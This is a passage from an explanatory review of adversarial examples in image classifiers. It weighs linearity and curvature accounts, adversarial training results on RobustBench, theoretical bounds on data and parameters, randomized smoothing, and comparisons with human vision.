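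The departure from linearity fell about a hundredfold when the number of steps rose from two to four, and the robustness was no longer illusory. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) adds a similar linearity penalty to low-compute adversarial training to prevent this kind of collapse.

Because of masking, a network's resistance to one gradient attack is weak evidence of robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested their wide network with gradient attacks of up to 100 steps, which lowered its robust accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. A gradient-free attack left accuracy at 44.5%. If masking had produced the robustness, this attack should have lowered accuracy much further than the gradient attacks did.

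### Radial basis function networks

The penalty experiments favour straighter networks, but the strongly bent radial basis function network of Goodfellow and colleagues showed some resistance to attack, with very low confidence on the attacked digits it got wrong. It also gave no class a probability above 50% on any of 10,000 images of random noise. A maxout network gave a class more than 50% on 98% of the images, and a linear softmax classifier did so on 60%.

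The network still misclassified more than half of the attacked digits, so it was resistant only to making confident errors. An attack with repeated steps might have caused more errors, because the fast gradient sign method finds the worst perturbation for a two-class linear classifier but not for a bent one.

A bend can still help if it is in the right place. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a linear classifier can't stay constant around each training point and also give different points different outputs. A network with a hidden layer can do both, as the robust network of Vardi and colleagues does by using thresholds. A robust classifier can therefore be flat near the data and bend further away. This fits both the call for more non-linear models and the finding that networks should be straighter close to each picture.

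### Measurements from 2026

Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied the bend in individual units by replacing ReLU with smooth functions whose maximum curvature they could set. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, robust accuracy peaked at maximum curvatures between 4 and 10 and fell on either side. They trained one network per setting and explain the result by the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, so it is little evidence of how the mapping bends between a picture and its adversarial version.

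In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (August 2026), Durgule examined how the gradient changes direction during an attack. He trained three versions of a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, one normally and two adversarially, with limits of 0.1 and 0.2 per pixel. He then recorded 20-step attacks on 3,000 correctly classified pictures per network and measured the cosine between gradients at successive steps, which would be 1 on a straight surface.

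| Adversarial training limit | Cosine at the first step, attack limit 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 75.3% | 68.2% |

Durgule contrasts the cosines with the robust accuracies at 0.2, where the network with the less stable gradients is far more robust. But he measured the cosines during attacks limited to 0.1, and at that size the two networks are about equally robust. This suggests that two networks can be equally robust even if the gradient turns much more in one of them. If the gradients are very small, a change in their direction may do little harm.

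The most detailed measurements are in *How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues, November 2026), a study of image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features. The researchers increased the size of a perturbation until the change in the features differed from the straight-line prediction by more than about 10%, in squared length or in direction. In random directions, the median size at which this happened was between 0.05 and 0.31 grey levels per pixel for the seven trained encoders tested. In the most sensitive direction, a perturbation of 1.2 grey levels moved the features at most 18% as far as the slope predicted. The mapping in these trained networks is therefore far from straight, even over changes too small to see.

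Szymkowiak and colleagues also tested DeepFool, an attack that treats the logits as linear, steps just past the nearest predicted boundary, and repeats until the answer changes. If the logits were linear, the first step would always succeed. Across four ImageNet classifiers, it succeeded on only 8.5% to 39.4% of pictures, but the median first step produced 66% to 94% of the predicted change in the logit gap. The slope therefore accounts for most of the distance to these errors, which are usually slightly further away than it predicts because the logits bend. These first steps were tiny, with medians of 0.06 to 0.13 grey levels, so they are weak evidence about perturbations of several grey levels.

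Szymkowiak and colleagues' results on adversarial training seem to contradict the finding that it straightens a network. In 50-layer networks trained with increasing limits, the slope's predicted effect fell by a factor of about 41, but the straight-line prediction still failed at about 0.2 grey levels. They measure bending relative to the slope, however, so a network can become much less curved in absolute terms without its straight-line prediction holding over a longer distance. In the formula above, the curvature term reaches 10% of the slope term at r = 0.2g/ν. If slope and curvature both fall from 10 to 1, that distance stays at 0.2, while the distance to the error grows from 0.095 to 0.73.

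### Separating slope from curvature

Separating slope, curvature and distance resolves much of the dispute. Ordinary networks aren't linear over the distance of a typical perturbation, so the literal form of the linear account is wrong. But its main claim, that steep slopes bring errors close to the data, is largely right for the nearest errors. With the same slopes and no curvature, the ImageNet classifiers that DeepFool attacked would still have made errors when images changed by about a tenth of a grey level. Curvature matters more at the larger perturbation limits that researchers usually test, where attacks that take repeated steps find many errors that a single step misses.

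A gentle slope at the picture does not guarantee safety, because the mapping can become steep a short distance away. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that earlier attempts to penalise slopes alone had not produced convincing robustness on complex datasets. It remains unsettled how much bending contributes to a trained network's mistakes once the slopes are small.

An experiment could answer this by applying the penalties to the gaps between logits instead of the loss, which would remove the curvature that softmax adds. Researchers could fine-tune three copies of an ordinary network, reducing only the slopes at the training pictures in the first, only the remainder over perturbations of up to eight grey levels in the second, and both in the third. They would have to keep the average logit gap the same in all three, because shrinking every logit would reduce slope and curvature without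 moving the boundary. To rule out gradient masking, they could then search for the smallest successful perturbations with many random starts and with gradient-free attacks. If the first copy were nearly as robust as the third, steep slopes would be the main cause. If it stayed fragile, and the slopes at its pictures did not predict the errors, bending would be a separate cause that training also has to remove.

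## Whether better training can remove the errors

The curvature and linearity penalties changed only the training objective, yet they raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from zero to between 36% and 53%. At least some of the errors near ordinary pictures therefore come from the choice of weights. Researchers disagree about whether the data and the number of dimensions force the remaining errors whatever the weights are, or whether a better training method could find weights that avoid them.

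### Training on the worst nearby input

Adversarial training replaces the loss at each training picture with the loss at the worst perturbation of that picture. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the goal essentially as

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

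where θ stands for the weights, y is the label of picture x, and no coordinate of δ may exceed a limit ε. Finding the exact maximum for a deep network would take far too long. Training instead approximates it with a few steps of projected gradient descent on the pixels, then takes one ordinary step on the weights. With ten attack steps per picture, training costs about nine times as much.

The one-input network's ordinary training loss is 0.115 with or without the bump that causes its errors. But if the attacker can move each training point by up to 0.5, the average worst-case loss is 1.73 with the bump and 0.25 without it.

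Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial training practical in 2014 by using a single gradient-sign step and giving equal weight to the original and altered digits. With changes of up to 0.25 per pixel, a maxout network's error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% to 90%. The adversarially trained network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. The test used the same one-step attack as the training, so gradient masking may have made the improvement look larger than it was.

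Madry and colleagues addressed this weakness in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by training on attacks built up over repeated steps. *Auto-ART* (2026) credits them with formulating adversarial training as a min-max problem and with setting the field's standard test, which uses CIFAR-10 images with each pixel changed by up to 8/255, or eight grey levels.

### Results on a common test

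A weak attack makes any network look robust, so published figures are hard to compare. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, attacks every network with the same set of four methods, called AutoAttack, and lowers a network's score if anyone finds a stronger attack. The table gives some of its results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The third, fourth and fifth rows are for the same 70-layer design.

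| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Madry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 70 layers, no added pictures, 2020 | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 70 layers, 100 million synthetic pictures, 2021 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 70 layers, 50 million synthetic pictures, 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 94 layers, 300 million synthetic pictures, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

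The last row shows the current leader, from Bartoldson and colleagues. A competing defence first scored 75.3%, but an attack adapted to its design cut that to 73.1%. Another defence fell from 18.5% to 7.4% under a better attack, and three more published methods have robust accuracies below 0.3%.

Robustness is harder to achieve with more classes. At the same perturbation size, the best network on CIFAR-100 has an ordinary accuracy of 75.2% and a robust accuracy of 42.7%. On ImageNet, where perturbations are usually limited to 4/255, the most robust model in RobustBench's downloadable collection has an ordinary accuracy of 78.6% and a robust accuracy of 59.7%. An ordinary 50-layer network in the same collection has an accuracy of 76.5%, which falls to 0% under attack.

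Adversarial training usually lowers ordinary accuracy somewhat. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared networks from RobustBench with ordinary ones of exactly the same design. The robust networks were less accurate by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The newest network in RobustBench dated from 2024, so the recent lack of improvement may be partly due to a lack of entries.

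### How much data robustness needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a task on which one training example is enough for high accuracy but not for robustness. The inputs have d coordinates. One class has average θ and the other −θ, where the coordinates of θ have a typical size of 1. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ proportional to the fourth root of d hides these averages. They proved that any training method needs a number of examples of at least the order of

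ε²√d / log d

to resist changes of up to ε per coordinate.

A linear classifier shows where the √d comes from. Suppose every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, σ is 0.6 times the fourth root of d, and ε is 0.5. The classifier's weights are the average of n training inputs, with the signs reversed for inputs from the second class. With one example, it is about 99.7% accurate on new inputs. But each weight contains a random error of typical size σ/√n. These errors mostly cancel on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can make them all add up. The classifier needs about 4 examples before a typical input's score outweighs the attack if inputs are the size of CIFAR-10 pictures, and about 27 if they are the size of ImageNet pictures.

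Natural pictures are not Gaussian, so the theorem shows only that robustness can require more data, not how much it requires for photographs. The gains from synthetic pictures fit this idea, but the programs that drew those pictures had learned from the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, so they could not add new facts about cats or ships. Robust accuracy for the 70-layer design still rose by more than 13 points. Some of the improvement may come from other changes in training. The rest suggests that earlier training had not used all the useful information in the original photographs.

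### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a limit on networks that fit noisy labels more closely than the noise warrants. If such a network has p parameters and fits n examples in d dimensions, its Lipschitz constant is at least about

√(nd / p)

for inputs scaled to a length of about 1, leaving out constants and logarithms. About n parameters can be enough to fit the labels, but a smooth fit needs about nd.

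For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million parameters. If only the 216 directions that hold 95% of the variance matter, the estimate falls to 11 million. The 70-layer network in the table has 267 million parameters, more than either estimate, but its robust accuracy is only about 71%. So size doesn't seem to be the main obstacle on CIFAR-10, although the missing constants make the comparison rough.

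The law can also be avoided. It applies to networks that memorise noise in the labels, and a network that sees each synthetic picture only once has little chance to memorise that noise. The proof also assumes, as the theorems about spheres and cubes do, that the data show concentration of measure, and natural pictures may not.

### A projected ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far more computing power could take adversarial training. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality. For perfect synthetic pictures, one of their formulas for the loss is

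loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. The other constants come from fitting the formula to the results. The fit implied that N and D should grow at about the same rate, and that the previous record holder was too large for its training budget. A network with less than a third as many parameters, trained with the same amount of computation, then beat it by about one point.

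The formula, extrapolated much further, predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. This is hundreds of millions of times the computation used to train the 73.7% network, and an extrapolation that large is probably unreliable. The projection is good evidence that scaling up this approach is impractical, but it is weak evidence about other methods because it covers only one family of networks trained in one way.

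To find out what might cause the ceiling, three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the best network. The team counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures no longer showed their original class. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people made the same mistake, often because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class.

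For about 7% of the whole test set, a change of eight grey levels was enough to make the original label wrong. The true class of these images has changed, so they are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, and no training method should be expected to get them right. Leaving them out raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

The people's average accuracy would be 90.5% if they also correctly labelled every picture the network got right. This is very close to the projected ceiling, but the agreement could be partly luck. Only three people labelled the pictures, and all of them were involved in the study. The attack was also aimed at the network, so the figure doesn't measure how people would do against an attack aimed at them.

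### Randomized smoothing

A robust accuracy measured by attacks can fall whenever someone invents a better attack. Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the attack. In the version that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, the user adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of a picture, runs an ordinary network on all of them, and takes the most common answer. If that answer's true share under the noise is at least p, where p is above one half, no change shorter than an L2 distance of

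σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter it. With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, the distance is 0.58.

Ford and colleagues used the same formula for the distance to an error across a flat boundary. For the guarantee here, a flat boundary is the worst case. Among all networks that give a particular answer on a share p of the noisy copies, a network with a flat boundary needs the smallest change to the picture before that answer loses its majority. The guarantee therefore holds however sharply a network's boundary curves.

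The guarantee has limits:

- It covers the majority vote, not the network's answer on a single picture.
- Like a guarantee from a Lipschitz bound, it doesn't say that the answer is right.
- The user has to estimate p from a sample, so there is a small chance that the guarantee is false.
- The network has to recognise noisy pictures, and using more noise to cover larger distances makes it less accurate.

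On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed correct answers for 49% of pictures against any change of up to 0.5 in L2 distance. Spread evenly over a picture's 150,528 coordinates, a change of 0.5 shifts each one by only a third of a grey level. The usual attack limit of four grey levels per coordinate allows an L2 distance of 6.1, about twelve times as large. Some large classifiers are therefore provably free of errors close to many pictures, but the proven distances are short.

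### What human vision proves

The fact that people are robust does not prove that robust classifiers are possible, because the comparison is uneven. An attacker can compute how a network's answer depends on every pixel, but has no such access to a person's brain.

Perturbations made with neural networks can still fool people. Bartoldson and colleagues describe an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues in which perturbations made with ordinary networks fooled people, but only when viewing time was limited. Gaziv and colleagues fooled people with small L2 perturbations of ImageNet pictures, without relying on short viewing times. Their perturbations worked better when made with adversarially trained networks. Human vision is therefore good evidence that a classifier can be much more robust than an ordinary network, but not that it can have no errors close to any picture.

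Robust networks and people also classify unusual pictures differently. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers labelled differently. For example, one network classified a picture as a lion and the other classified it as a race car. Sixty people chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture. The four classifiers matched a person's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other people matched it 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

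The near-even split follows partly from the design. When two networks give opposite answers to a two-way choice, exactly one of them agrees with any given person, so the average over the four networks had to be 50%. One network could still have agreed with people much more often than the others, but none did.

The better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training constrains a network only within a small distance of natural pictures. It can succeed there and still leave boundaries elsewhere that make no sense to people.

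### Whether scale alone helps

Larger models and training sets have greatly improved ordinary accuracy, but CLIP, which matches pictures to text and learned from a massive collection of both, still makes these errors. Salvatore and colleagues report that natural pictures typically score about 0.3 for similarity to a matching description such as "an image of a cat", and that white noise scores about 0.25. Gradient steps on the pixels can raise the score of noise above 0.6, twice that of a typical real picture.

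The scaling study's test of GPT-4 was milder, since the attack targeted another network. GPT-4 labelled 44% of the 2,629 pictures correctly, while the three people averaged about 64%. The pictures are only 32 pixels across, which may explain some of that gap.

Language models can also serve as classifiers, for instance to detect spam, and an attacker can add text to the input instead of changing pixels. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) compared models of many sizes on several such tasks. Larger models were not consistently more robust without adversarial training. During adversarial training, larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to improve but more computation. Attackers who used more computation succeeded more often against models both with and without adversarial training.

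In these tests, scale helped most when the models were also trained to be robust. These models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the results don't rule out robustness appearing at a larger scale, but they give little reason to expect it.

### How the rival accounts have fared

Adversarial training protects almost three quarters of CIFAR-10 test pictures against changes of up to eight grey levels. The errors near different pictures must therefore have common causes that training can address. If they were isolated accidents scattered around every picture, removing those near the training pictures would do little for new ones.

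Goodfellow and colleagues were right that networks have to be trained specifically for robustness. They also suspected that resisting attacks would take more strongly non-linear models, and better optimisation methods to train them. That shift has not happened so far, and the leading CIFAR-10 networks are large versions of a standard design, trained by gradient descent.

The strongest form of the geometric account no longer holds. On CIFAR-10, unlike on the two spheres, a network can become far more robust without making fewer ordinary errors. The leading robust network makes slightly more of them than the ordinary network, 6.3% against 5.2%. According to the theorem about the cube, if a class filled the cube evenly, at most 14.5% of its pictures could be both classified correctly and safe from changes of up to 0.5 in L2 distance. Croce and colleagues list a network with a robust accuracy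 of 85.0% at that size. Natural pictures must therefore be more compact than the theorem's worst case. A weaker version of the account, in which geometry makes robustness difficult but not impossible, could still be true.

The success of adversarial training fits the explanations that attribute the errors to training. But those explanations don't predict how robust training can make a classifier, so the results are only a weak test of them.

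Ilyas and colleagues expect networks to lose accuracy when they give up fragile patterns. Most do, but the loss has shrunk. The network with 85.0% robust accuracy has 95.5% ordinary accuracy, compared with 94.8% for the ordinary network in the same list. An ordinary network trained with the same care and the same synthetic pictures might be more accurate still, so giving up fragile patterns may still reduce accuracy somewhat. If so, the fragile patterns contribute little on CIFAR-10 that sturdier ones can't replace. The larger losses on CIFAR-100 suggest that fragile patterns matter more when classes are harder to tell apart. Larger networks do help, as the superposition account predicts, but they would also help under several of the other accounts.

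About a fifth of valid CIFAR-10 pictures still fool the best network, and whether better training can remove these errors is still in dispute. A single network that classified nearly all of these pictures correctly, and held up against attacks designed for it, would show that neither the data nor the dimension makes the errors unavoidable. Proving that they are unavoidable would require showing, from measured rather than assumed properties of natural pictures, that no classifier can exceed some robust accuracy. Failed attempts aren't enough, because a later method might succeed. Either result would also need a better test set, in which a large panel of independent people confirms that each attacked picture still shows its original class.
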